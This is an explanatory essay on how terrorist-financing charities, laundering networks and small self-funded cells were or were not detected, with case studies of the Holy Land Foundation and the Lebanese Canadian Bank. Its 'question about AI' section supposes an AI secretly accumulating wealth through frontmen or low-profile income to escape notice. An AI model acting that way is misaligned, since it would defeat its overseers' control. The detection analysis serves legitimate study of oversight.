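# Large Terrorist Financing Organizations and Small Cells: How Each Was or Was Not Detected, and Which One a Wealth-Accumulating AI Would Resemble

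## What terrorist financing is and what it means to detect it

Terrorist financing is the raising, moving and spending of money or goods for terrorist activity, whether the source is legal or criminal. Known cases vary widely in size. The Benevolence International Foundation, a charity in Illinois, publicly raised millions of dollars. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US government froze its assets on suspicion that it supported al-Qaeda, which put it out of business. Other people have used their wages and savings to pay for attacks that cost less than a used car, without any bank noticing.

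The *International Convention for the Suppression of the Financing of Terrorism* (1999), a United Nations treaty, provides the main legal definition. Under Article 2, a person commits the offence by providing or collecting funds with the intention that they be used for a terrorist act, or in the knowledge that they will be. It is an offence even if the act never happens and the money is never spent on it. Because the crime depends on what the person intends or knows, a $500 transfer to support an armed group can look identical to one sent to support a cousin in the same town.

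Terrorist financing includes goods as well as money. Bauer and Levitt, in *Funding in Place* (2020), point out that groups such as Hezbollah and the Islamic State spend much time and effort procuring weapons and explosive material, which may never appear in any account as a payment to a terrorist.

### Organizations and attack cells

The term "terrorist financing" covers two different activities. *Combating Terrorist Financing in the United States*, a chapter of a 2004 staff study for the 9/11 Commission, separates the money a cell needs to live, train and strike from the fund-raising that keeps a whole group going.

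A *financing organization* is a lasting structure that raises or moves money for a terrorist group, usually without carrying out attacks itself. The best-known American example is the Holy Land Foundation, a Texas charity whose leaders were convicted in 2008 of supporting Hamas. An *attack cell* is a person or small group that prepares and carries out a particular attack. A cell is *self-financed* when its own income, legal or criminal, covers all its costs and it has no known outside support.

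An attack usually costs far less than a large organization handles. The commission's staff estimated that the 1998 bombings of US embassies in East Africa cost about $10,000 and that September 11 cost $400,000 to $500,000, of which roughly $300,000 passed through US bank accounts over nearly two years. Benevolence received more than $15 million between 1995 and 2000, and the Global Relief Foundation, another Illinois charity that the government froze, sent $3.7 million abroad in 2000 alone. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a charity may spend most of its income on the relief work it advertises, and the staff considered it an open question whether Benevolence had funded al-Qaeda at all.

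Money also passes between large organizations and small cells. The Treasury Department's *2026 National Terrorist Financing Risk Assessment* repeats a report that the Afghan-based branch of the Islamic State transferred at least $2,000 in digital assets to the men who attacked Moscow's Crocus City Hall in 2024. Although this money came from outside the cell, a payment of that size would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary one.

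### Why it is not money laundering

Money laundering makes criminal income look legal, whereas terrorist financing often puts legal income to criminal use. Most bank controls were developed to catch laundering, and the 9/11 Commission's staff thought they worked reasonably well for that purpose, because drug trafficking produces large amounts of cash that someone has to get into the financial system. A bank can compare a customer's activity with what it would expect from that customer. For example, a large cash deposit is normal for a supermarket chain but suspicious from a person whose only declared income is a Social Security check.

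Terrorists' transactions tend to look normal for the type of customer making them. A foreign student receives a wire from overseas and then makes many small withdrawals, or a charity that raises money for Chechnya sends money there. After the September 11 attacks, the FBI drew up a profile of the hijackers as bank customers. They arrived at banks in groups, gave their occupation as student, spent heavily on flight schools and first-class airfare, and received wires from the United Arab Emirates. The 9/11 Commission's staff observed that this profile would help to catch another plot exactly like September 11. A consortium of large New York banks worked with government investigators for two years on a more general profile of terrorist operatives and concluded that nobody could produce one.

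The staff's 2004 findings on al-Qaeda apparently still hold for lone attackers and small cells, despite two decades of better software. *Comprehensive Update on Terrorist Financing Risks* (2025), from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards in this field, describes racially motivated lone attacks as leaving few or no red flags in the financial system. The Treasury Department makes much the same point about self-funded attackers in general. FATF does list some early signs, such as sudden use of prepaid cards or cash deposits that don't fit a person's circumstances. But it treats the unexplained deposits as a possible sign that the person is working with a wider network, so they are evidence of the network more than of a lone attacker.

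The contrast with laundering has limits. Many terrorist groups get part of their money from extortion, kidnapping and drugs, and whoever handles those proceeds must hide their criminal origin and faces the same risks as a launderer.

### The tools

A *suspicious activity report* is a report that a bank or other regulated firm files with the authorities about conduct it finds suspicious. In the United States it goes to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, a bureau of the Treasury. A teller may notice something odd, or software may flag transactions that are out of character for the account, which an analyst then reviews. If the suspicion remains, the bank has 30 days to file, and 30 more if it cannot identify a suspect. Firms must also report cash transactions above $10,000, whether or not they are suspicious. Sanction Scanner's *Terrorist Financing Red Flags*, a compliance vendor's guide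 that draws on Treasury figures, gives the filing threshold for suspicious activity as $5,000 for many institutions and $2,000 for money services businesses such as remittance shops. Those businesses filed almost 72 percent of the terrorist-financing reports between 2020 and 2022, a figure that counts reports whether or not the customer was guilty.

The September 11 hijackers' wire transfers ranged from $5,000 to $70,000, large enough to report, but no institution filed a report on any of the nineteen. The 9/11 Commission's staff concluded that even in hindsight none should have, because nothing in the transactions was suspicious. The closest any bank came to raising an alarm was when a branch refused to cash a check for Marwan al-Shehhi, who had shown identity documents with different addresses, and the bank issued a routine internal alert about possible fraud. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance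 with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, the manual US examiners use to inspect banks, calls suspicious activity reporting the cornerstone of the system but acknowledges that no bank can in practice detect every illicit transaction. Regulators now seem to want fewer and better reports. Money Laundering News' *Suspicious Activity Reports* (2025) interprets the Treasury's October 2025 guidance as steering banks towards high-value information and away from routine filings based only on the size of a transaction.

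*Designation* is an official listing that makes dealings with a person or group illegal and allows the state to freeze their assets. In the United States, the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control keeps the list, and every bank checks its customers against it. The UN Security Council and many governments keep their own lists. Designation can end an organization overnight, but it cannot uncover an unknown one, because officials must already have the name. It is also weaker evidence of guilt than a conviction. Roth, Greenburg and Wille note in their 2004 *Monograph on Terrorist Financing* that the US government can shut down a domestic organization on classified evidence, with only a deferential review by a judge afterwards, and can block its assets while it is still investigating.

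Listing a group as a terrorist organization also changes whether its funding counts as terrorist financing. By December 2025 the US government had designated fifteen Latin American cartels and other criminal groups as foreign terrorist organizations. Money that funded one of these cartels in 2024 was drug money, and the same kind of money in 2026 is terrorist financing, even if the cartel's bookkeeping has not changed. Any count of the large organizations that authorities have "found" depends partly on these designations.

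A *correspondent account* is an account that one bank holds for another. Suppose a customer of a Beirut bank with no US branch wants to pay a supplier in dollars. The Beirut bank keeps a dollar account at a bank in New York and sends it an instruction. The New York bank debits that account and passes the money on to the supplier's bank. Because its customer is the Beirut bank, the New York bank may know very little about the person behind the payment. The 9/11 Commission's staff cite Russian and US shell companies that moved billions of dollars through correspondent accounts at the Bank of New York and Citibank. Correspondent accounts also give the US government leverage over banks it does not regulate. Under Section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, the Treasury can forbid American banks to keep these accounts for a foreign bank that it finds to be a primary money laundering concern. A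 bank that loses them can hardly deal in dollars.

Wiretaps are another way to detect terrorist financing, outside the banking system. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 lets federal agents intercept communications inside the United States for intelligence purposes, with an order from a special court that meets in secret. The agents must show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent, a category that includes international terrorist groups. They don't have to be preparing a prosecution, and before 2001 they often weren't. Roth and colleagues describe FBI agents who had learned a good deal about some of the largest suspected fund-raising groups in the country but had no plan for stopping them. A barrier between intelligence and criminal work kept the files from prosecutors. The barrier was partly real and partly a matter of what officials believed the law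 required.

*Exposure* is the point at which the authorities know what a structure is, which can be years before they act. That point can be hard to identify. Roth and colleagues distinguish seeing that a charity has "links" to terrorists, through acquaintances or phone calls, from proving that it pays them. Investigators can often find links but struggle to prove payment, partly because the money goes overseas and foreign records are hard to get.

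### Four ways a case can turn out

What starts a case decides how much credit the financial controls deserve for it.

Sometimes a payment, an account or a purchase starts the investigation, which makes it a *financial trigger*. American regulators claim in their *SAR Quality Guidance* that suspicious activity reports have often helped to "initiate or supplement" major investigations, including terrorist financing cases. Only the reports that initiated an investigation would count as triggers.

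In other cases an informer, a wiretap or a foreign intelligence service supplies a name, and investigators then follow the money. This is *financial tracing*, and it can work even when the transactions are small and ordinary. In August 2001 the US government had reason to believe that Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi were al-Qaeda operatives inside the country. Both had accounts in their own names at small New Jersey banks. They paid for hotel rooms with debit cards, and on August 27 al-Hazmi used his to buy tickets for the flight they hijacked. Nobody searched for their accounts in time, and an agent at that time would have had to ask thousands of banks one by one. A procedure under Section 314(a) of the PATRIOT Act now lets investigators send a name to all of them at once. In one terrorism case, conventional work had found two accounts, and the procedure found nineteen more.

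How well tracing prevents attacks is harder to judge. The retired founder of the FBI's terrorist financing section told the commission's staff that his system would now find al-Mihdhar "in a heartbeat", but he had built the system himself. In the one domestic search that the staff describe in any detail, the people tracked turned out not to be terrorists. The staff also report successes abroad but give no details.

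The third possibility is *reconstruction after an attack*, when investigators work out the attackers' finances. Almost everything known about the hijackers' money comes from such reconstruction, including the roughly $26,000 they sent back to a facilitator in the Emirates in the last days before the attacks. FATF says police discover most of the useful financial information about racially motivated lone attackers only after the attack.

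Some structures are *never found*. Nobody can count these, which weakens any claim that large organizations get caught, because the only ones on record are those that were. A country with few cases doesn't necessarily have little terrorist financing either. FATF reports that 69 percent of the jurisdictions it and its partner bodies assessed had major or structural deficiencies in investigating, prosecuting and convicting terrorist financing.

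Much of the argument over whether financial controls work comes from confusing triggers with tracing. Critics point to self-financed cells that no bank flagged. Bauer and Levitt, both former Treasury officials, answer that the critics misunderstand the aim of the controls, because financial intelligence extends well beyond the reports that banks file. Both sides can be right, since the controls may be poor at raising a first suspicion but very good at building on one.

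### Three meanings of scale

The claim that big structures get caught and small ones don't is too simple, because "big" can mean a large amount of money, a large number of people and links between them, or long *persistence*, which is how long a structure keeps operating and transacting. Each could plausibly raise the risk of discovery. Large sums attract a bank's attention, each additional person might talk or already have a tapped phone, and a long life gives investigators time. In the well-known cases all three tend to occur together, so it's hard to tell which one led to discovery.

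The amount of money and the size of the network do not always go together. Mohammed Azharuddin Chhipa, a Virginia man whom a US court sentenced to 30 years in May 2025, raised money on social media, travelled hundreds of miles to collect some of it by hand, and sent more than $185,000 in digital assets for Islamic State members in Syria over about three years. The nineteen September 11 hijackers, who had an international organization behind them, received about $130,000 by wire. Chhipa had donors and a co-conspirator in Syria, so he was not strictly alone. An heir who quietly spent an inheritance on an attack would be a clearer example of a large amount with no network.

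Al-Qaeda's central leadership shows the opposite combination. Its budget was about $30 million a year before 2001 and a few million by 2004. Bauer and Levitt give an estimate of less than $1 million by 2010. In 2005 its deputy leader wrote to the head of the Iraqi affiliate to ask for money. Some of the budget's fall reflects lower costs, since the largest expense before 2001 was about $20 million a year for the Taliban. Yet the organization survived on very little, and in 2026 the Treasury Department still ranked al-Qaeda and the Islamic State as the world's most lethal terrorist groups.

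### The question about AI

The same distinctions apply to a *wealth-accumulating AI*, an AI system that gathers money or other assets for purposes its developers and overseers did not approve. The comparison concerns how hidden money is detected and does not assume that such a system would have any interest in terrorism. In both cases, each transaction might be legal and ordinary while the purpose behind it is the problem. The AI might resemble a financing organization, with accounts in the names of *frontmen* (people or companies that hold property for someone who stays hidden) and regular bills for *compute*, the processing power that AI systems need to run. Or it might resemble a self-financed cell, with a modest, ordinary income that gives nobody a reason to investigate. Which is more likely depends on how much money, how many helpers and how much time its purposes would require, and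 on which of those three leads to detection.

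## How the Holy Land Foundation was found out

The Holy Land Foundation for Relief and Development raised money publicly for more than a decade, under its own name and through ordinary American banks. The FBI was recording its leaders by 1993, the Treasury Department closed it in 2001, and a jury convicted five of its officials in 2008. Burns (2026), the agent who led the investigation from 2001 to 2008, called the case the largest successful terrorism financing prosecution in American history in his Senate testimony, *Hidden in Plain Sight*. The charity's size helps explain why prosecutors had so much evidence to show a jury, but as far as the public record shows, it had little to do with how the FBI first came across the charity.

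### How the charity worked

Shukri Abu Baker founded the charity in Indiana in 1988 as the Occupied Land Fund. He later incorporated it in California with Ghassan Elashi and Mohammad El-Mezain, renamed it the Holy Land Foundation, and in 1992 moved it to Richardson, a suburb of Dallas, across the street from Elashi's computer company, Infocom. The fullest public account is King (2011), *United States v. El-Mezain*, the Fifth Circuit appeals court's ruling on the convictions. It leans towards the prosecution because the court had to view the trial evidence in the light most favorable to the verdict.

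The charity raised money at conferences, seminars and festivals around the country, and on conference calls where people could listen to a speaker and then donate. It also ran internet appeals and put out buckets in mosques and ethnic markets, according to CBS News' *Money Freeze A Long Time Coming*, an Associated Press report from December 2001. Donations from 1992 to 2001 came to about $56 million and grew fastest at the end. They rose from $6.3 million in 1999 to $13 million in 2000, according to *Holy Land Foundation for Relief and Development International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (Watson, 2001), the FBI memorandum that asked the Treasury to act against the charity.

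Much of the money went to *zakat committees* in the West Bank and Gaza. Zakat is the share of income that practicing Muslims give to charity, and the committees are local bodies that collect and spend it. Mohammed Anati, who ran the charity's Jerusalem office, described the process to Israeli investigators in 1995. His staff sent the Texas office lists of needy people. The Texas office transferred money to the committees' bank accounts, and his staff then checked that the people listed had received it.

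The US government charged that between 1995 and 2001 the charity sent about $12.4 million abroad with the intent to support Hamas. King itemizes the payments to six committees that, on the trial evidence, Hamas controlled:

| Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|
| Islamic Charitable Society of Hebron | $1,674,954 |
| Jenin Zakat Committee | $554,500 |
| Ramallah Zakat Committee | $494,252 |
| Nablus Zakat Committee | $475,715 |
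| Tulkarem Zakat Committee | $366,585 |
| Qalqilia Zakat Committee | $295,187 |

These add up to about $3.9 million, less than a third of the charged sum. King also lists $485,468 for an Islamic Science and Culture Committee, but those payments ran from 1991 to 1996, so some came before the charged period. Some of the remaining charged sum probably went through the charity's own offices in the territories. Watson reported that by 2000 these offices were receiving more money, while direct transfers from Texas to the committees had shrunk or stopped.

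The prosecution argued that the committees belonged to Hamas's social wing, which runs schools and hospitals, wins popular support for the group and looks after the families of prisoners and suicide bombers. Money for the social wing, it said, therefore helped Hamas as a whole and freed other money for violence. The prosecution did not accuse anyone of paying for a particular attack.

Individual payments looked like welfare. Israeli police who searched the Jerusalem office in May 1995 found a request for eighteen transfers to families of men Israel had deported to Lebanon. Sixteen were for between $100 and $200, and two were for $400. According to the Israeli government, one of the $400 transfers went to the mother of a man serving a life sentence for murder. Israeli analysts saw a pattern in the lists, in which people with no known tie to Hamas received smaller monthly sums. Abu Baker told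 the Associated Press that the charity did not single out the families of suicide bombers, that he thought fewer than ten had received aid, and that he would not punish a child for what the father had done.

### How the FBI came across it

The earliest tips on the public record are about people around Hamas, and the charity appears in the record later. In April 1992 an FBI informer described Mohammad Al-Hanooti of New Jersey as an active Hamas supporter who reportedly held fundraising events. In November 1992 the Israeli government told the FBI that Abdelhaleem Ashqar, an activist living in the United States, was moving money to Hamas in the West Bank.

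In January 1993 Israel arrested Mohamed Salah, a Chicago man carrying $97,000 in cash. Burns cites a *New York Times* article from that February reporting that Salah had named the charity as part of a Hamas network in the United States. His statements are disputed. In *Secrets and Lies*, his lawyers write that Israeli interrogators obtained his confession by torture.

The FBI already had wiretap warrants on several people who organized a meeting in Philadelphia that autumn, according to the Investigative Project on Terrorism, an advocacy group that campaigns against Islamist organizations. Agents listening to Ashqar learned of the plan. They recorded a planning call in September that included Abu Baker, and from October 1 to 3 they secretly recorded the meeting at a Courtyard by Marriott hotel. Other agents watched who came and went.

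The participants met a few weeks after Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization signed the Oslo Accords, which Hamas opposed. They discussed how to derail the peace process and how to keep raising money. Abu Baker told them to call Hamas "Sister Samah", which is Hamas spelled backwards, and to describe the meeting as a joint workshop if anyone asked. According to Watson, they agreed that most of the money they raised in future should go toward strengthening Hamas and weakening the new Palestinian self-government.

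The FBI took no particular interest in the Holy Land Foundation until 1993, according to Oliver Revell, who ran the bureau's Dallas office in the early 1990s. The target was Hamas, and the charity "came up in conjunction", he said in Fox News' *Critics Say U.S. Moved Too Slowly Against Muslim Charity* (2001). According to the FBI's *No Cash for Terror* (2008), agents began to look into the charity's financial ties to Hamas in 1994.

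These dates are consistent if the FBI was watching suspected Hamas members by 1992 or early 1993, heard the charity's leaders among them in Philadelphia, and then opened an investigation of the charity. But nobody has said publicly why agents began to listen to Ashqar. The Israeli warning of November 1992 is an obvious possible reason, but this can't be confirmed while the wiretap applications remain secret. A tip from a bank can't be ruled out, though Revell, Watson and the FBI's 2008 statement don't mention one.

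From about 1994 the FBI tapped the telephones and fax machines of the charity and of Abu Baker, El-Mezain and Mufid Abdulqader, who performed at its events. The taps soon picked up a quarrel over money. Ashqar had arranged a fundraising tour by a Hamas leader, Jamil Hamami, and wanted the proceeds for his own educational fund, but the charity wanted them too. Mousa Abu Marzook, the head of Hamas's political bureau, ruled in the charity's favor, and in March 1994 two senior Hamas figures went to Ashqar's home in Mississippi to explain the decision.

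That episode is strong evidence that the charity was connected to Hamas, since Hamas wouldn't normally settle an independent charity's fundraising disputes. So by the spring of 1994, more than seven years before the government closed the charity, the FBI had a fairly good idea of what it was.

### A public charity with a disputed purpose

Until January 1995, the charity could legally support Hamas under American law, and it did so more or less openly. It advertised in magazines that praised Hamas, one of which printed a poem by Abu Baker in which he wrote, "we will not accept other than Hamas." It deposited checks on which donors had written "for Palestinian Mujahideen only" in the memo line. In March 1993, Abu Baker told a Dallas newspaper that he was wiring $60,000 a month to the occupied territories.

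The transfers were made openly, and a bank that had studied these accounts would have found a Palestinian charity sending money to Palestinian charities. To see anything wrong, someone had to know who controlled the committees and what the people in Texas intended.

In January 1995 President Clinton designated Hamas a terrorist organization by executive order, and in 1997 the State Department added it to its list of foreign terrorist organizations. The charity kept paying the same committees, but people talked differently in public. Mohamed Shorbagi, who represented the charity in Georgia, testified that songs and speeches at its events no longer mentioned Hamas. A 1997 flier for a fundraising conference call had English on one side and Arabic on the other, and only the Arabic side named the speakers, whom prosecution experts identified as senior Hamas figures. So what concealment there was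 mostly hid the charity's purpose.

Israel acted first, searching the charity's Jerusalem office in 1995, closing it for a year in 1996 and banning the charity in May 1997. That December, Israel arrested Anati, who told interrogators that some of the aid went to Hamas. He later recanted, and an Israeli military court found that the sums reaching Hamas were minor compared with the charity's overall aid to families. He served a few months for working for an illegal organization.

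The American government waited until after September 11, 2001, to act against the Holy Land Foundation, although federal agents had raided Infocom six days before the attacks. On November 5 Watson sent his memorandum to the Treasury. On December 3 the Treasury designated the charity, and the next day it froze about $5 million and seized the contents of offices in four states. Revell thought the government should have acted as soon as it determined the money was going to Hamas.

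Fred Moss, a former federal prosecutor, cited Justice Department limits on investigating religious groups as a reason for the delay. Mark Briskman of the Anti-Defamation League said the Clinton administration was worried about its standing with Arab governments while it led peace talks. The barrier between intelligence and criminal investigators probably contributed to the delay too.

A grand jury did not indict the charity and its leaders until 2004. The first trial ended in 2007 with a partial verdict and a mistrial on the remaining counts. The jury at the second trial convicted the defendants on all 108 counts on November 24, 2008. Abu Baker and Elashi received 65 years each, Abdulqader 20, and El-Mezain and Abdulrahman Odeh, who ran the New Jersey office, 15 each. The Fifth Circuit upheld the convictions on December 7, 2011, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case the following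 year.

### What the bank records did

Prosecutors drew on evidence from many sources, but evidence the government collected after 2001 can't have led to the charity's discovery.

The wiretaps came first, running around the clock for several years and capturing tens of thousands of calls. In one call, two days before the 1995 designation, Odeh called a Hamas suicide attack a "beautiful operation" and El-Mezain approved. In another, from 1999, Omar Ahmad told an employee to send money to Lebanon. Ahmad held no position at the charity but belonged to the *Palestine Committee*, which the Muslim Brotherhood had set up in the United States to support Hamas. The Brotherhood is the older Islamist movement from which Hamas grew.

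The most explicit papers came from the homes of Ashqar, which the FBI secretly searched in 1994, and Ismail Elbarasse. Burns dates the Elbarasse search to 2004, three years after the charity closed, although King mentions both searches together in a passage on surveillance that began about 1994. The Elbarasse papers included bylaws that called the Occupied Land Fund the Palestine Committee's "official organization" for fundraising, and a chart with Marzook at the top. They described the structure better than almost anything else in the case, but if Burns is right about the date, they did not help uncover it. Agents also found papers at Infocom, including security guidelines for agreeing on cover stories for meetings and hiding documents while travelling.

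Videos, mostly from the early 1990s, showed Hamas leaders at the charity's events and Abdulqader's band singing in praise of Hamas. Some came from the charity's offices, and others had been buried in the backyard of a house where a bandmate had lived. Shorbagi, who had pleaded guilty in a separate case, testified under a plea agreement that the charity existed to support Hamas. He described a closed meeting in 1994 at which a Hamas leader spoke about the participants' role in helping Hamas.

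The Israeli military supplied files it had seized from the committees after a suicide bombing at a hotel. They included posters of suicide bombers, videos of school ceremonies and a report on an internal Hamas election, which had been folded very small and hidden in the office of the Hebron society's head.

Bank and card records tied all this together. Three examples give an idea of how investigators used them:

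- American Express records confirmed that the people heard on the wiretap had travelled to Philadelphia, and that the charity had paid for at least eleven trips by two Hamas speakers between 1990 and 1994.
- Abu Baker said under oath that the charity's only connection with Marzook was a single donation. Investigators found that it had paid Marzook and his wife $30,000 in 1988 and 1989.
- In 1988 the charity sent more than $250,000 to a firm called K&A Trading, through a Swiss account held by a man whom an expert witness identified as a Hamas financier. Three months after the last payment, he sent Marzook about $1.3 million.

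The K&A payments are perhaps the only ones that might have seemed odd to a banker at the time, because K&A was not a charity and agents found no explanation for the payments in the charity's books. Even so, the charity was free to support Hamas in 1988.

Payments after 1995 mattered more to the convictions. In King's view, perhaps the strongest evidence of support after the designation was the testimony and financial records showing that the charity still paid the same committees as before. Without the wiretaps and papers, those records would have shown only that the charity kept its old partners.

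No public evidence shows that a bank record triggered the investigation. Investigators traced money through bank records to check what they had heard and to prove what they already believed. For example, Salah told his Israeli interrogators that he was to receive money from Elbarasse for Hamas's military operations, and American bank records showed that Elbarasse had put about $740,000 into Salah's account in the months before the arrest. If Salah confessed under torture, the deposits are still real, but they can't show what the money was for.

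### The criticism and the Fifth Circuit's answers

The charity said the government had relied on a foreign power, and its spokeswoman claimed in 2001 that 97 percent of what she had read in Watson's memorandum came from Israel. That figure is hard to believe, because much of the memorandum rests on FBI wiretaps and American bank records, but Israeli sources did supply much of the evidence about who received the charity's money.

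The Charity & Security Network, an advocacy group for nonprofits, also objected that prosecutors spent the first four of five weeks at the second trial on the defendants' political views and ties to suspected militants, much of it from before the designation. King answered that earlier conduct could show what the defendants intended when they later sent money to the same places. This seems logically right, though it means that lawful speech from 1991 helped convict people of payments made years later. The trial judge told the jury that it could not convict anyone simply for holding or expressing beliefs.

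The secret surveillance also drew complaints. Agents had warrants for it from the special intelligence court, which does not require probable cause of a crime, though the *Factsheet* from Georgetown University's Bridge Initiative calls it warrantless. The defense argued that the warrant applications contained serious misstatements and asked to see them. The Fifth Circuit read the applications in private and refused. It accepted the trial judge's finding that the errors were typographical or clerical, and it held that the government had shown the required probable cause even without the erroneous statements.

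Translation was a recurring problem. In July 2004, according to a *New York Times* report excerpted by the Pluralism Project, the charity complained to the Justice Department's inspector general that the FBI had built its case on a distorted translation of Israeli intelligence material. On appeal, the defense raised the difficulty of searching the defendants' recorded calls for proof that they had meant to obey the law. Most of the calls were in Arabic and untranslated, and the government let only defense lawyers with security clearance hear the classified ones. One translator lost his clearance, and the lawyers gave up on the others because the process was unwieldy. The judges replied that the defendants had taken part in the calls and could have asked for particular ones by date or by the other person's name, but this would have been hard to do from memory, since there were tens of thousands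 of calls over several years.

Two Israeli witnesses testified under false names. "Avi", a legal adviser to the Israeli Security Agency, told the jury that Hamas controlled the committees, and "Major Lior" vouched for files seized by the Israeli military. The defense could not investigate either man's past. The Fifth Circuit upheld the arrangement because Hamas seeks out and publishes such officers' identities, and because the defense had received more than twenty volumes of the material behind Avi's opinion. On cross-examination, defense lawyers still got Avi to concede that he had never visited a zakat committee, and they brought out that searchers had found no Hamas material at some of the committees he considered Hamas-controlled.

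The court did find errors. Shorbagi should not have testified that Hamas controlled particular committees, because he had learned it from newspapers, leaflets, the internet and friends. The judge should also have excluded three documents that Israeli forces had taken from the Palestinian Authority's headquarters, because nobody could say how their authors knew what they wrote. The judge at the first trial had excluded those documents, and the jury that saw them at the second trial convicted. But the Fifth Circuit reviewed the rest of the evidence and found the errors harmless because the wrongly admitted evidence was merely cumulative.

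The US government had never designated any of the committees, and the defense's most substantive argument was that it had to do so before a donation became a crime. The defense also noted that the US Agency for International Development had given money to one committee that Avi said Hamas controlled. At trial, a Treasury official answered that the department lacks the resources to list every branch of a terrorist group. He said that giving to an unlisted branch is a crime if the donor knows of the connection, but not otherwise.

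The Fifth Circuit held that he should not have given this legal opinion, since prosecutors had not called him as an expert, but it let the verdict stand because an expert had told the jury much the same thing. The defendants did not argue on appeal that the evidence was too weak to convict them. Several outside organizations argued that the jury instructions on the material support charges violated due process, but the court declined to rule on this because no defendant had raised it.

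## How the Lebanese Canadian Bank was exposed

The Lebanese Canadian Bank was Lebanon's eighth-largest bank, with 35 branches and more than $5 billion in assets. In February 2011 the US Treasury accused it of laundering money for an international cocaine network, and by the end of the year the bank no longer existed. Ayman Joumaa, a Lebanese trafficker who had lived in Medellín and owned a hotel in Beirut, was at the center of the network. American officials said that part of the money went to Hezbollah, the Lebanese political party and armed group that the United States has listed as a foreign terrorist organization since 1997.

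Joumaa's network charged drug traffickers a fee to launder their profits, whereas the Holy Land Foundation asked for donations in its own name. The network counts as a terrorist financing organization only if Hezbollah took a share, and the public evidence for that is weaker than the evidence for the laundering.

### The circuit

The most detailed account is the *Verified Complaint* (2011) of the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, which opened a civil suit against the bank and several other companies. An agent of the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) swore to it, but the bank settled before a trial could test it. The prosecutors alleged that the money moved as follows:

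1. An exchange house in Lebanon, a business that changes currency and sends money abroad, had its bank wire dollars to a used-car buyer in the United States. The wire went through the Lebanese bank's correspondent account at an American bank.
2. The buyer bought cars at auction and shipped them to West Africa, mostly to the port of Cotonou in Benin. Some buyers traded for themselves, and others earned a few hundred dollars per car.
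3. Dealers in Benin sold the cars for cash.
4. Couriers carried this cash to Lebanon along with money from cocaine sales. Some flew from Benin, and others drove through Togo to Ghana and flew from Accra.
5. Exchange houses in Lebanon took in the cash and deposited it at the bank, which sent out the next wires.

Car sales could be used to explain the cash. In July 2010 police in Togo stopped Oussama Salhab, whom the prosecutors call a Hezbollah operative, with about $798,000 and €312,000 in a hidden compartment of his car. He told them that he part-owned a shipping company and that the money came from selling cars. This may have been partly true, since he did run car and shipping businesses. He then paid an associate to arrange his release.

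The scheme was also profitable. Maltz (2017), the DEA official who oversaw the case, estimates in the testimony *Attacking Hezbollah's Financial Network* that the profit on each car was about 20 percent. According to an indictment that the prosecutors cite, Joumaa's organization also charged its suppliers in Colombia and Venezuela 8 to 14 percent of the money it laundered.

Investigators identified $329.6 million in wires for buying and shipping cars between January 2007 and early 2011:

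| Lebanese bank | From the Ayash and Ellissa exchange houses | From other customers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lebanese Canadian Bank | $170.8 million | $59.0 million | $229.9 million |
| BLOM Bank | $27.7 million | $65.5 million | $93.2 million |
| Middle East and Africa Bank | $1.9 million | $1.5 million | $3.4 million |
| Federal Bank of Lebanon | $2.8 million | $0.3 million | $3.1 million |

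The DEA published the better-known figure, that Joumaa's network laundered as much as $200 million a month, in January 2011, when the Treasury designated Joumaa, nine other people and nineteen companies and other entities. The DEA said the money moved through several channels. Two weeks later, the Treasury applied the same figure to the bank in *Treasury Identifies Lebanese Canadian Bank Sal as a "Primary Money Laundering Concern"*. Neither agency published a calculation to support the figure.

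The car wires average less than $7 million a month, a small fraction of $200 million. Both numbers could be right, because "as much as" describes a peak and the wires cover only the money sent out to buy cars. For comparison, travelers crossing from Togo in 2007 and 2008 declared about $1.2 billion in US currency to Ghana's customs service. Lebanese nationals declared $845 million of it, or about $35 million a month, and some of that must have come from legitimate car sales.

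*Finding that the Lebanese Canadian Bank SAL is a Financial Institution* (2011), from the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), also describes a second circuit. The bank wired dollars to Asian suppliers of consumer goods, who shipped the goods to Latin America. Sales there brought in local currency, which the network used to pay the drug producers. This method is known as the Black Market Peso Exchange. Nobody has published a total for it, so outsiders can't check the $200 million estimate.

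### How drug agents reached the bank

The DEA took credit in the title of its announcement, *Drug Investigations Lead To Treasury 311 Patriot Act Designation Against Lebanese Bank*, and the published accounts support its claim. Maltz traces the case to 2004, when DEA agents in Miami opened a money laundering investigation called Operation Titan. Their informants infiltrated the Oficina de Envigado, a crime group in Medellín. The Colombian police began their own investigation, and over two years the two forces identified a Lebanese money launderer who worked with the group.

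The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Sale of bank with Hezbollah ties reveals funding sources*, a reprint of a December 2011 *New York Times* investigation, reports that Colombian wiretaps picked up a man nicknamed "Taliban", who turned out to be a Lebanese trafficker called Chekri Mahmoud Harb. In June 2007, Harb met an undercover DEA agent in Bogotá and told him that his route ran by sea to Jordan and then overland through Syria. He boasted that he could get 950 kilograms of cocaine into Lebanon within hours. According to the agent, Harb smiled and nodded when the agent remarked that he must have Hezbollah connections.

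The traffickers then gave the agent a total of $20 million to launder. He was about to meet Harb again in Jordan when the CIA, which now wanted a part in the case, made him postpone the meeting. Harb became frightened. He was later convicted in the United States of drug trafficking and money laundering, but the agents had lost their route into the organization above him.

They found another through a phone call. Someone who had arranged for a courier to collect cocaine money at a Paris hotel called a tapped phone connected to Harb and the cartel. The pickup was a police sting, and the caller remarked that he had just lost a million euros. His calm struck one of the agents listening, who said there were usually "bodies in the street" after a loss like that. The agents already knew that a major launderer was using a phone in Lebanon, and now learned his name, Ayman Joumaa. An American team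 sent to investigate him found the used-car trade, then the exchange houses and the Lebanese Canadian Bank.

Sources disagree about when the case began. The Senate Drug Caucus said in a 2013 report on West African trafficking that it started in South America in 2006. The *New York Times* called it a six-year inquiry, which would put its start in about 2005. These dates probably refer to different stages of one investigation that grew out of Operation Titan.

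None of these accounts mentions a bank report as the starting point. A report could still have played some part, because American law forbids banks to reveal that they have filed one. But FinCEN had good reason to publicize the value of the reports it collects, and in its finding it credited only "law enforcement and other sources". Financial records became important once the agents had names. FinCEN reviewed all dollar wires to or from the two main exchange houses between January 2004 and December 2008, and found that in 72 percent of them an exchange house had sent the money through the Lebanese Canadian Bank. This tracing helped investigators understand the network after wiretaps had led them to it.

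### What the banks could see

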